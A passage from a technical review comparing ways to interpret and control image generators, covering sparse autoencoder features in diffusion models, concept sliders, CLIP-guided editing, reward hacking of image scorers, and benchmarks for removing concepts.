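In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on FLUX.1, a multimodal diffusion transformer with 12 billion weights. They trained most of their SAEs on the fast version of the model, using 256 × 256 pixel images generated in a single step.

At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never became active. The SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance, because most of the variation in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions, and a small number of features could cover those and leave out the rest. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

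They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, to test how easy the features were to describe. The model received pictures with the active areas painted blue, wrote an explanation, and judged whether other pictures matched it. SAE features generally scored higher than the network's own units, although a few units scored exceptionally well. A method that uses recorded activations as features, rather than training new ones, scored about as well as the SAEs and needs much less compute.

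Steering often produced the expected effect, but only when the prompt was already related to the feature. A feature for anime style changed a picture of "a cartoon" but not one of "a person". The door units in the church GAN similarly depended on suitable surroundings. Subtracting features sometimes worked too, but removed only small details. This limit matters for the bedroom because turning off a lamp is a subtraction. The evidence consists of examples, with no success rate.

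### Editing the features of the text

Editing the text encoder's output avoids part of the timing problem, because the output stays the same at every denoising step. In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the output of T5, a text encoder that both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use. The SAE has 65,536 features, about 300 of which are active for each token, and was trained on about 800 million tokens.

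To find the features for laughing, they encode "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and take each feature's highest value over the tokens of each prompt. They then divide the value in the second prompt by the value in the first. A feature at 2 in both has a ratio of 1, while one that rises from 0.1 to 3 has a ratio of 30. The features with the highest ratios form the edit direction *d*. Since one pair can mislead, they repeat this for 100 pairs written by GPT-5 and take the main direction that the results have in common. The edit changes the vector *e* of a single token:

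*e*′ = decode(encode(*e*) + ω*d*)

If a picture shows a woman and a child, changing only the token "woman" makes only her laugh, and ω sets how hard.

Kamenetsky and colleagues tested 432 combinations of a picture and an edit, all showing people, at three to five strengths each. They compared LPIPS with the rise in a score for how well the picture fits the new description, and report that SAEdit balanced the two better than all the rival methods. In a user study with 390 responses, people preferred SAEdit's results overall 70% to 71% of the time against three rivals and 93% against FluxSpace. One rival, Concept Sliders, trains a separate addition to the weights for every edit, whereas SAEdit reuses one SAE.

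The edits fail when the generator closely links two attributes. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. The text vector may have changed in the right way, but the image network still rendered it according to its own associations.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, automated the labelling of features. They trained an SAE on a late layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, kept the roughly 10% of features that respond to nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and used each one to steer four pictures. A vision-language model then described how the steered pictures differed from the originals. The resulting label describes a feature's effect on the picture, so it is more useful for control than a label based on what activates the feature.

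They checked the labels with CLIP on 100 combinations of prompt and attribute. The original pictures had a similarity of 0.264 to their prompts. The steered pictures had a similarity of 0.216 to the same prompts, and 0.228 to the prompts with the attribute added. The small rise from 0.216 to 0.228 is statistically clear but hard to interpret, because they don't report how similar the original pictures were to the extended prompts. If adding the attribute to the prompt raised the original pictures' similarity just as much, the rise wouldn't be evidence that steering worked. The drop from 0.264 to 0.216 also shows that the steered pictures fit the original prompts less well.

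Olson and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5 much harder to steer and attributed this to its three text encoders. They trained one SAE on the output of all three, and many of the SAE's features had no clear meaning. SAEdit changed only the vectors from one encoder, T5, and produced consistent example edits on the same family of models, so the choice of SAE may have caused part of the difficulty.

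Researchers can also decide in advance what the features should mean. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts such as "blond hair" and "on horseback", and gave each concept its own block of ten coefficients. Training took 12 minutes. When they swapped hair colours in Stable Diffusion 3.5, all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected showed the new colour. They say this task may be easy, and report that the edits sometimes change other parts of the picture.

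### Features that follow a picture through time

Most SAEs for diffusion models treat each step separately or use the same features at every step. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, instead trained one on whole sequences of activations. They generated 50,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recorded one layer's activations at six points during the 50 steps.

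These recordings give a rough measure of how much activations shift. Predicting that each recording will match the previous one explains 57% of the variance in the later recordings, and a fitted linear prediction explains 67%. Activations therefore change gradually, but a direction chosen at one step won't fit another step perfectly.

This continuity creates a problem for an ordinary SAE, because most of what it has to reproduce is content carried over from earlier recordings. If a lamp's glow enters at the third recording and stays, the corresponding activation might be 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Yeung and colleagues' method, ReSAE, predicts each activation from the previous one and trains on the first activation and the prediction errors. In the simplest case, this sequence becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which shows when the glow appeared. Reversing the predictions then turns each feature back into a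 direction for every step.

With ReSAE, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between recordings, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw sequences. To test whether this timing was real, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the switch point from the change in the features.

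| Input to the classifier | Correct, all features | Correct, five most informative features |
|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% |
| SAE trained on raw sequences | 31% | 33% |
| Same features shared by all steps | 35% | 32% |
| Separate SAE for each step | 63% | 42% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Separate SAEs did best when all features were used, because each of their features belongs to one step and so reveals the answer. But they can't show how a feature continues from step to step. On a diffusion transformer, with three possible switching points and five features, ReSAE identified the correct point 62% of the time, compared with 54% for an SAE that receives the step number.

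Better information about timing has not yet led to clearly better control. ReSAE steered images about as well as the other designs, and most differences were within the margin of error. It also reproduced the raw activations less accurately than the SAE trained on them, explaining 47% of the variance compared with 58%. Yeung and colleagues leave open what the individual features mean and what they cause.

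### Why a readable feature may not be a useful control

As with GAN units, a feature that is active where an object appears does not necessarily cause the model to draw that object. The images that activate a feature show what its encoder responds to, but an edit adds the feature's decoder direction, which may have a different effect in later layers.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this gap on a larger scale in *D-Scope*. They trained 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that generate pictures in one step. The SAEs covered five layers, three ways of keeping coefficients sparse, and five ways of preparing the activations.

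Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful set of features. In one case, the explained variance was nearly perfect, at 0.9997, but only 1.5% of the features, fewer than 300, had been active during the last 256,000 training tokens. Only 0.5% of the sampled features were active in at least 64 different pictures, the minimum D-Scope needs to work out what a feature shows.

Both figures can be true because explained variance gives the most weight to large variations. Suppose one direction accounts for 99.99% of the variance, and lamps, curtains and everything else account for the remaining 0.01%. A single feature that captures the large direction would then have an explained variance of 0.9999 but give no control over the lamps.

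D-Scope can also find features without descriptions or a finished target picture. For each feature, it collects the 64 picture patches that activate it most. SigLIP 2, a model that matches pictures with text as CLIP does, turns each patch into a vector, and a weighted average of these vectors represents the feature. D-Scope then picks the feature closest to the vector for the user's request. A request for "red dress" can lead to a feature for dresses in general, which doesn't help if the picture already shows a dress. The contrastive version therefore subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching.

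The edit adds the chosen direction *û*, scaled to length 1, inside a mask *M* at every denoising step:

*h*′ = *h* + *M*ρ*R*(*t*)*û*

*R*(*t*) is the typical length of an activation vector at step *t*, so a strength of ρ = 0.15 always means a push of 15% of that length.

Xu and colleagues tested 100 requested changes, including colours, materials and patterns, in ten settings each. SigLIP 2 measured how much better the masked region fitted the request, and LPIPS measured how much the rest of the picture changed. The table gives both in thousandths for one of the best sets of features. SANA-Sprint was derived from SANA, which is slower and uses the same features.

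| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: outside change | Nitro: gain | Nitro: outside change | SANA: gain | SANA: outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, same noise | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 | 39.3 | 421 |
| Full difference between original and target activations | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 | 34.8 | 219 |
| One feature, direct search | 26.2 | 164 | 21.5 | 56 | 23.1 | 224 |
| One feature, contrastive search | 33.4 | 166 | 21.7 | 52 | 30.0 | 242 |

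The full difference requires a finished target picture, so it is useful only as a reference. One well-chosen feature achieved up to 86% of the full difference's gain. Every set of features produced a positive average gain, so features that match a request usually push the picture toward it.

But how well they work depends on more than the match. Contrastive search chose from the same features as direct search and had a higher average gain in all 45 comparisons. On Nitro it usually changed the surroundings less, but on SANA it changed them more with every set of features. A feature relevant to a request can therefore still have side effects elsewhere. More features to choose from helped when few were usable at the start, but didn't consistently help sets that already offered more than 12,000. Xu and colleagues recommend testing control separately from both reconstruction and the number of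 usable features.

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to measure success. For each picture, they also reported the strength that gave the highest SigLIP 2 gain. People didn't rate the edits in this benchmark. Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 in these ways for every set of features, so the inflation matters less for comparisons between sets.

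### How hard, where and when to push

Increasing the strength doesn't always improve the result. In one D-Scope example, doubling ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 left the gain in the target region unchanged but nearly doubled the change outside it. The best strength varies from picture to picture, so an engineer has to try several and judge the results by eye or with a scorer.

A mask limits where the direction is added, but its effects can spread beyond the mask. Attention lets every location in the image use information from every other, so an edit to a dress can alter the wall behind it. This is why the table's values for change outside the mask can be large. They also differ between generators, with one feature causing about three times as much change outside the mask on SANA-Sprint as on Nitro.

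Two papers time their edits differently. Shabalin and colleagues steered FLUX during only the first five of seven steps, because steering at all seven caused visible artifacts. Kamenetsky and colleagues start with a weak edit and strengthen it toward the end. In their example of an angry face, an edit of constant strength also altered the hair and necklace, while the gradually strengthened one did not. The two results are compatible if early steps matter most for objects and layout and late steps for expressions and texture. Leaving the last two steps unsteered on FLUX may also have let the network correct artifacts from the edit, though Shabalin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

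### Few layers or many?

An engineer who edits a layer also needs to know whether that layer affects the picture. Causal tracing tests this by running a model on an intact prompt and a corrupted one, then swapping activations between the runs to see which swaps change the picture. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) applied this method to objects, styles, colours and actions in Stable Diffusion.

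*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that the earlier work found a single decisive place in the text encoder, but that causal tracing has drawbacks on newer models. It proposes giving a few cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, the full prompt might name an artist while those layers receive a version without the name. If the artist's style disappears from the picture, those layers control the style. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) measures how much each word contributes to the picture in each layer, and treats the layers with the largest contributions as responsible.

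All of these methods trace something that the prompt mentions. A prompt for "a bedroom" doesn't say whether the lamps are on, so something else must determine this. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied such choices. They generated pictures from vague prompts such as "a photo of a person" and had a classifier label the results. For each layer and step, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations.

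In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes generally worked better after self-attention layers, where locations in the picture exchange information, than after cross-attention layers, and they worked best near the middle of the U-Net. A successful probe shows only that a layer contains the information, which could have come from an earlier layer. Zaleska and colleagues therefore added the probe's direction to the activations of two to four self-attention layers, to make groups of people appear in more equal numbers.

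They measured the distance between the actual and desired shares. For gender, 0 means an equal split, and the unedited model's 0.564 corresponds to a 90 to 10 split. Age and race have more categories, so their scales differ.

| Method | Where it acts | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Latent Editing | Bottleneck | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| H-Distribution | Bottleneck | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
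| Latent Direction | Bottleneck | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| DiffLens | SAE features at the bottleneck | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Zaleska and colleagues | Two to four self-attention layers | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |

Editing a few layers clearly works and changes FID little. But the table doesn't support the paper's claim that its method debiases better than all earlier ones, because DiffLens did better on gender and age, and Latent Direction did better on age and race. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Zaleska and colleagues took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper.

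The method also needs examples of both outcomes. Stable Diffusion rarely generated old people unless prompted to, so Zaleska and colleagues added prompts such as "a person with gray hair" to get enough of them. A probe for unlit lamps would have the same shortage of examples, and prompts may not produce enough of them.

So the responsible region can span only a few layers, but within a layer the useful direction typically runs across many channels. A single D-Scope feature mixes up to 1,152 channels, unlike the one StyleGAN2 channel that brightened lamps. Setting a few units to zero would therefore be a crude edit here, as it was for the church generator's watermarks.

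## Can an objective be used to find or drive an internal control?

When a useful direction runs across hundreds of channels, nobody can find it by switching units one at a time, but an optimizer can do much of the search. GAN Dissection, for example, follows a gradient to choose its 20 units. Other methods combine scores with internal parts in four ways. They use a score to choose or train the control, let the optimizer change only part of the generator's representation, compute the score on activations instead of the finished picture, or add a layer of named concepts to a trained generator.

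### Choosing style channels with CLIP

Wu and colleagues needed example pictures of an attribute to find its StyleSpace channel. Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, replaced the examples with a written description. To find the channels for grey hair, their method runs as follows:

1. CLIP turns "a face with grey hair" and "a face" into vectors, averaged over many phrasings. The difference between the two, scaled to length 1, is the text direction Δ*t*.
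2. For each style channel *c*, the generator makes 100 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair has the channel five standard deviations above its starting value, and the other has it five below.
3. CLIP turns both pictures into vectors, and their difference Δ*i*<sub>c</sub> shows what the channel changes.
4. The channel's relevance is the average of Δ*i*<sub>c</sub>·Δ*t*, which is high when the change in the pictures matches the change in the text.
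5. The edit moves each channel in proportion to its relevance and ignores channels whose relevance is below a threshold β.

Suppose a channel for hair colour has a relevance of 0.30, one for wrinkles 0.12 and one for the wall behind the person 0.02. A threshold of 0.2 changes only the hair, while a threshold of 0.1 also adds wrinkles. In the published example, lowering the threshold added wrinkles and altered the shape of the face. The right threshold depends on the request, since a user who asks for an older face wants the wrinkles too.

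Processing the pairs takes about four hours and is done once for each generator. Each edit then takes 72 milliseconds, compared with 98 seconds for optimizing one picture's latent code against CLIP. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, the edits looked very similar to those from StyleSpace when both changed the target attribute equally. The evidence is a set of example pictures and includes no measurements of side effects.

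The direction can also be reversed, so subtracting "grey hair" darkens the hair. To turn a lamp off, a user could therefore describe a lit lamp, which CLIP handles better than an unlit one, and subtract the resulting direction. The generator would still have to produce a good image of the unlit lamp. When Cui and colleagues turned down the lamp channel in the bedroom GAN, the change often left dark patches.

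### Training a slider for one attribute

Diffusion models have no style channels to rank. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, instead train a small LoRA addition to the weights for each attribute. For age, the target concept *c* is "person", and the opposites *c*<sub>+</sub> and *c*<sub>−</sub> are "old person" and "young person". The slider aims for

*p*∗(*x* | *c*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *c*) · [*p*(*c*<sub>+</sub> | *x*) / *p*(*c*<sub>−</sub> | *x*)]<sup>η</sup>

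This is the common target for outside control, with the logarithm of the ratio as the score and β = 1/η. Bayes' rule turns it into a rule for the predicted noise, as it did for classifier-free guidance:

ε∗ = ε(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *c*) + η[ε(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *c*<sub>+</sub>) − ε(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *c*<sub>−</sub>)]

In each round of training, the frozen model makes all three predictions for a half-finished picture. If they are 0.30, 0.36 and 0.28 at some pixel and η is 2, the target is 0.46. Training adjusts the LoRA weights until the model predicts 0.46 for the plain prompt "person". Afterwards, a user can scale the LoRA addition, as with DRaFT, and a negative strength makes people younger.

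One pair of prompts can pick up unwanted changes, such as a change in gender if the model draws old people more often as men. The full method therefore repeats the comparison within each group it should preserve, such as each race, and adds up the differences. Gandikota and colleagues tested the age slider on 2,500 pictures, with and without this safeguard and the low-rank limit.

| Version of the age slider | Rise in CLIP's score for the new age | Change from the original picture (LPIPS) | Share with changed race or gender |
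|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without preserved groups | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The low-rank limit roughly halved the unwanted changes to race and gender without weakening the edit. Prompt-to-Prompt raised the age score by only 1.10 and changed the picture more than the slider did, with an LPIPS of 0.15. When used to make objects rusty, the two methods had nearly the same effect on the score, but the slider again changed the picture less.

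A slider can also repair common faults. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and in 22% of pictures made from the same prompts and noise with a "fix hands" slider. In about 80% of comparisons, raters chose the pictures made with another slider, for general realism. But FID improved when that slider moved the other way, so using FID to set its strength would have made the pictures worse.

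A slider is made by fine-tuning, but it works like an internal control because its creator knows its effect and can turn it up or down.

Pairs of pictures can replace the prompts. The LoRA addition then learns to produce the "before" pictures at a strength of −1 and the "after" pictures at +1. Using pairs made by a StyleGAN, Gandikota and colleagues transferred the effect of single style channels, such as one for the distance between the eyes, to a diffusion model. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses a similar idea to switch the lights in a scene on or off. It trains a compact addition on very little data, and the sign of the addition's strength sets the state of the lights. Sliders have also become a standard comparison for newer methods, including *CASL* (2026), which edits sparse features, and *FreeSliders* (2025), which needs no training.

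### Finding directions before naming them

StyleCLIP and Concept Sliders need someone to name the change first, which is a problem for users who don't know what a generator can vary. According to Adobe Research (2025), a team there first built sliders for the parts a person would think of when drawing a dog, such as its ears and snout. But the generator's dogs varied more in other ways, such as how closely they resembled a golden retriever or a pit bull, so the team decided to look for such variations directly.

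The result is a method by Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*. It generates about 5,000 pictures for one prompt, turns them into CLIP vectors and uses principal component analysis to get their main directions *v*<sub>i</sub>. It then trains one LoRA slider per direction, with the loss

1 − cos(Δφ<sub>i</sub>, *v*<sub>i</sub>)

where Δφ<sub>i</sub> is the change that slider *i* makes to a picture's CLIP vector. The loss is 0 when the slider moves pictures exactly along its direction and 1 when it moves them at right angles to it. Finding 64 sliders takes under two hours on one graphics card. A language model then looks at pairs of pictures and names each slider.

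The main test used SDXL-DMD, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only four steps but tends to draw the same picture repeatedly. When three random sliders were switched on for each picture, users found the results more diverse than the original model's in 72% of comparisons and more useful in 66%. A general set of 64 sliders also improved FID on everyday captions from 15.5 to 12.1, close to the slower model's 11.7, while the pictures matched their captions about as well as before.

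GANSpace applies the same analysis to a generator's internal vectors, whereas SliderSpace applies it to CLIP's description of the finished pictures. SliderSpace's directions therefore capture only variations that CLIP distinguishes, and Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the directions inherit CLIP's biases. The analysis also favours common variations. A property present in half the pictures contributes about 25 times as much variance as an equally visible one present in 1% of them, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If only 1% of bedroom pictures are unlit, SliderSpace may therefore not produce a slider for the lamps.

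### Confining a score to a painted region

A score for the whole picture gives an optimizer no reason to leave the rest of the room alone. In Bau, Andonian and colleagues (2021), in *Paint by Word*, a user paints over a bed and types "purple bed", and only the bed should change. The method takes three steps:

1. Black out everything outside the painted region, so that CLIP scores only the bed.
2. Split the generator's internal representation at the edge of the region. The values outside keep their original settings, and the optimizer may change only those inside.
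3. Raise CLIP's score for the bed, with a penalty for any change to pixels outside the region.

The second step is essential because the same style values control every part of the picture. When Bau and colleagues restricted only the score, the bed turned purple but the rest of the room changed too. With the split, StyleGAN2 uses one set of style values inside the region and another outside. Cui and colleagues later did something similar for a single lamp.

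In a test with 3,000 edits to beds, two raters compared each edited picture with the original. The table shows how often both gave the same answer.

| Kind of request | Edited picture fits the words better | Edited picture is more realistic | Edited picture is less realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 72.8% | 13.1% | 48.8% |
| Texture | 46.5% | 18.2% | 34.1% |
| Shape | 31.7% | 25.4% | 27.2% |

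Colour edits worked best but also looked least realistic. Some had visible faults such as blurred colours. Others looked fine but showed unusual things, such as a gold bed in a cream-coloured room, so the low realism ratings were partly due to unusual requests.

### Scoring the activations

An objective can also measure what is happening inside the network. Attend-and-Excite, which Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses images that leave out objects named in the prompt. At each early denoising step, it finds the highest value in each object word's attention map. The loss is 1 minus the lowest of these peaks. If "lamp" peaks at 0.7 and "cat" at 0.2, the loss is 0.8. The method then changes the half-finished picture slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which raises attention to the cat, and generation continues. The weights and the prompt stay the same.

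Diffusion self-guidance, from Epstein and colleagues in the same year, calculates more properties in this way. The average position of a word's attention, weighted by its strength, estimates where the object is, and the total attention estimates its size. To move the lamp left, a user can set a target position, and the gradient of the distance to that target becomes an extra guidance term. These scores take little extra compute because the network already computes attention. But they measure attention rather than the object itself, so the lamp may still be lit even when attention to "unlit" is strong.

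A small network can learn to predict other properties from activations. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues call this network a concept controller. A classifier labels generated faces as smiling or not, and the controller learns to predict the label from activations *w* partway through a frozen generator. To add a smile, an optimizer searches for a small change δ, at most 0.1 per activation, that makes the controller classify *w* + δ as smiling. The generator's later layers then produce the face from the altered activations.

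### Adding a readable layer

The concept controller reads activations but isn't part of the generator. Kulkarni and colleagues also built a version that is part of the generator, called the concept-bottleneck autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activations into scores for named concepts, plus 40 unnamed numbers for everything else. Its decoder turns the scores and unnamed numbers back into activations for the later layers. To add a smile, a user swaps the scores for "smiling" and "not smiling".

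The generator stays frozen while the new layer trains on three objectives. The decoded activations must reproduce the original picture, the concept scores must match a classifier's labels, and when two scores are swapped, the classifier's labels for the resulting picture must match the swapped scores. Training therefore optimizes the layer to be usable as a control as well as readable.

The main test used StyleGAN2 faces and eight concepts. The researchers tried to add each concept to faces that lacked it, then checked the results with separate classifiers. The unmodified generator's FID was 7.66.

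| Method | Edits that produced the concept | FID | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, swapped scores | 40.3% | 9.65 | 14 hours |
| Autoencoder's encoder with a search | 61.7% | 7.67 | 14 hours |
| Concept controller with a search | 68.0% | 7.65 | 6 hours |

Searching for a change suited to each picture worked better than swapping the scores, and it kept the pictures' quality. On a StyleGAN2 model of birds, the autoencoder's concept scores were right 81% of the time, but swapping them produced the concept in only 11% of pictures. A search with the same encoder raised this to 65%. As with sparse autoencoders, a layer that can be used to read concepts is not necessarily good for controlling them, even when training includes the control task.

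Human raters checked two concepts and largely agreed with the classifiers. The controller's success rate for smiles was 77% by both measures. For turning men into women, it was 27% according to the classifiers and 20% according to the raters, so the classifiers' figure was somewhat high. The same paper reports only about 7% success for classifier guidance on a diffusion model of small face images, compared with 42% for the controller. Stronger guidance can usually change a classifier's output much more, so that baseline may have been too weak for a fair comparison.

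### Does internal structure leave less room for reward hacking?

All these methods give an objective less to change than full fine-tuning does. That should make reward hacking harder, because most of the directions that exploit the scorer are no longer available. In the earlier example of an adversarial picture, tiny changes to 150,528 colour values raised a score by 1.5. If a change of the same total size had to stay within ten randomly chosen directions, it would typically raise the score by 1.5 × √(10/150,528), or about 0.012.

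However, meaningful internal directions are not random, and an optimizer can move far along them. Overall brightness is one such direction, and an optimizer can lower it until the image becomes the black rectangle that scores well on a lamp detector. Choosing directions by their score could make this worse, because channels that raise the score through the scorer's mistakes would rank highly. Restricting the optimizer to internal directions should therefore help against invisible pixel patterns, but much less against a scorer that gives high scores to the wrong kind of picture.

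The closest experiment on free and restricted weights is *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021), which fine-tuned StyleGAN2 to draw a new kind of picture, such as cats instead of dogs, using only CLIP and a description. When the generator was trained only to raise CLIP's score for how well its pictures matched the description, it added small pixel patterns that raised the score without improving the match, and its pictures became nearly identical. Gal and colleagues argue that this is less likely with a frozen generator because it tends to produce realistic pictures.

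They used that property to choose which layers to train. In each round, they froze the weights and optimized latent codes against CLIP, then trained only the layers whose codes had changed most. They also changed the score to reward pictures for moving in the direction from "dog" to "cat" in CLIP's space. With the new score, training only the chosen layers gave better pictures than training all of them, which supports the claim. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, and the biggest improvement came with the new score.

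*Paint by Word* shows that freezing the generator does not guarantee good pictures. Bau and colleagues kept all the weights fixed and changed only the latent code to match "a photo of a yellow bird flying through the air". Gradient steps kept raising CLIP's score while the picture looked less and less like a flying bird. They got better pictures with CMA-ES, which searches without gradients by drawing a cloud of random codes and moving the cloud toward higher scores. Its scores were lower, but human raters preferred its pictures for realism in 75% of comparisons and for accuracy in 66%, using a version that finished with some gradient steps. The generator and scorer were the same in both cases, so the search method also affects picture quality.

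*Paint by Word* uses different style values inside and outside the region, so its generator can draw pictures that the original could not. This lets users get their purple bed, but it also gives the optimizer more ways to make the region look unrealistic.

The low-rank test in Concept Sliders is often relevant to side effects but provides little evidence about hacking. The method's training target comes from the diffusion model's own predictions, so there was no separate scorer to exploit.

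Combined methods also have weaknesses of both objectives and internal controls. When Kulkarni and colleagues replaced their trained classifiers with CLIP's labels, success with the encoder search fell from 62% to 29%. When Gal and colleagues steered a face generator toward "doctor", it drew mostly men, so CLIP's associations passed into the weights. Combined methods are also limited by what the generator can draw. For example, StyleCLIP turned tigers into lions easily but had trouble turning them into wolves.

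The 2025 papers on SliderSpace and concept bottlenecks do not settle the claim. They measure variety, success and image quality, and both include human judgments, but their main comparisons do not compare restricted and unrestricted searches using the same scorer. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on reward hacking vary the rewards and penalties but not the set of internal directions. A direct test would train one generator twice on the same reward, once adjusting all its weights and once adjusting only a few chosen directions, and stop both runs at the same score. People and scorers not used in training would then judge which pictures had become worse.

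## Which strategy does better on the same task, and at what cost?

Papers on image control usually compare a new method with similar ones, so few directly compare steering a generator with objectives to changing its internal parts. Such a comparison is informative only if it uses the same generator, similar tuning effort and the same measures for both methods. Comparisons on three tasks come close enough to meeting these conditions to be worth examining: removing a concept, changing one attribute, and making pictures unlike the training data.

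### Removing a concept

A company may want its generator to stop drawing nudity or imitating a living artist. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted pictures would cost too much, so researchers try to remove the concept from the trained model.

Most of the comparisons use UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark with 20 objects, such as bears and waterfalls, and 50 artistic styles. It includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw all of them, along with classifiers that identify the object and the style in a picture. After a method removes bears from the model, the benchmark measures how often the classifier fails to detect a bear in pictures generated from bear prompts. It also measures how often the classifiers still recognize the other 19 objects and the styles.

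Fine-tuning methods train the weights on a removal objective. ESD does this by reversing classifier-free guidance. For example, the original model might predict noise of 0.2 at some pixel without a prompt and 0.3 with the prompt "bear". At a guidance strength of 1, ESD would train the model to predict 0.1 for "bear", which is as far below 0.2 as 0.3 is above it. SalUn uses gradients to find the weights that most affect its removal objective, then trains only those. It still counts as outside control because the objective determines which weights to train.

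Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, remove concepts from the inside. They switched off the cross-attention blocks of the model one at a time to see which block mattered most for objects and which for styles, then trained an SAE with 20,480 features on each of the two. To find the features for bears, they score every feature *i* at every denoising step:

score<sub>i</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub>(bears) / Σ<sub>j</sub> μ<sub>j</sub>(bears) − μ<sub>i</sub>(others) / Σ<sub>j</sub> μ<sub>j</sub>(others)

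Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the feature's average activation, taken separately for pictures with and without bears. If a feature accounts for 4% of all feature activation in pictures with bears and 0.5% in the others, it scores 0.035. A feature that is equally active in both groups scores about 0.

The method selects the highest-scoring features, one for each style and about two for each object. To remove bears, for example, when a selected feature is more active than its overall average, the method multiplies its activation by its average activation in bear pictures and by a negative number γ. With an activation of 2, a bear average of 1.5 and γ = −5, the new activation is −15. This pushes the picture away from bears more strongly than setting the feature to zero would.

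An SAE often spreads one concept over several features, which then have to be found. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) tie each concept to a single feature. They start with a trained SAE, assign each concept its highest-scoring feature, and continue training with labels taken from the prompts. For pictures that contain the concept, they add a loss term, −log σ(*v*), which falls from 0.69 to 0.05 as the assigned feature's raw activation *v* rises from 0 to 3. Another term discourages object features from rising and falling together with style features.

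The table shows the results for removing objects.

| Method | Type | Object removed | Other objects recognized | Styles recognized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| SPM | Fine-tuning | 71.3% | 90.8% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| CA | Fine-tuning | 46.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 64.1% |
| UCE | Closed-form weight edit | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% | 56.1% |
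| SAeUron | SAE | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| SAEmnesia | SAE | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% |

SalUn did best overall because it damaged other concepts least. SAEmnesia removed the target more often, but the classifier failed to recognize the style in about one in nine of its pictures, compared with one in 250 for SalUn. Methods within each strategy differ more from each other than the best method of one strategy differs from the best of the other, so the choice of method matters more here than the choice of strategy.

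The average can also mislead, because a model that removed nothing would score 0%, 100% and 100%, or 67% on average, if the classifiers made no mistakes. ESD and UCE both averaged less than that.

The SAE methods did clearly better on styles. SAEmnesia averaged 98.2% and SAeUron 98.1%, compared with 91.2% for ESD and 90.6% for SalUn. Cywiński and Deja could use the same two settings for all 50 styles but needed separate settings for each object.

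### Did the pictures stay good?

A high removal score doesn't guarantee a good picture. When Cassano and colleagues gave the labels too much weight in training, the generator produced completely white images. The benchmark would count nearly all of these as successful removals, because they don't contain the object being removed, such as a bear.

The usual check on image quality is FID, where lower is better. SAEmnesia scores 56 overall, compared with 61 for SalUn, 63 for SAeUron and 66 for ESD. But SAEmnesia's score averages 111 for removing objects and 1 for removing styles, so it describes neither task. Cassano and colleagues don't split the fine-tuning methods' scores this way, so SalUn's images after object removal could be better or worse than SAEmnesia's. CA has the lowest FID, 54, but a method that changes little tends to keep FID low, and CA failed to remove the object more than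 half the time.

Most of the example pictures in Cassano and colleagues' main text show a gentler edit than the one they scored, so the pictures aren't enough to judge which strategy does better. For those pictures, they used a γ of −1 and edited only the last 25 steps, to reduce visible faults. In the scored test, they edited every step, with an average γ of −6.6.

### Is the removal comparison fair?

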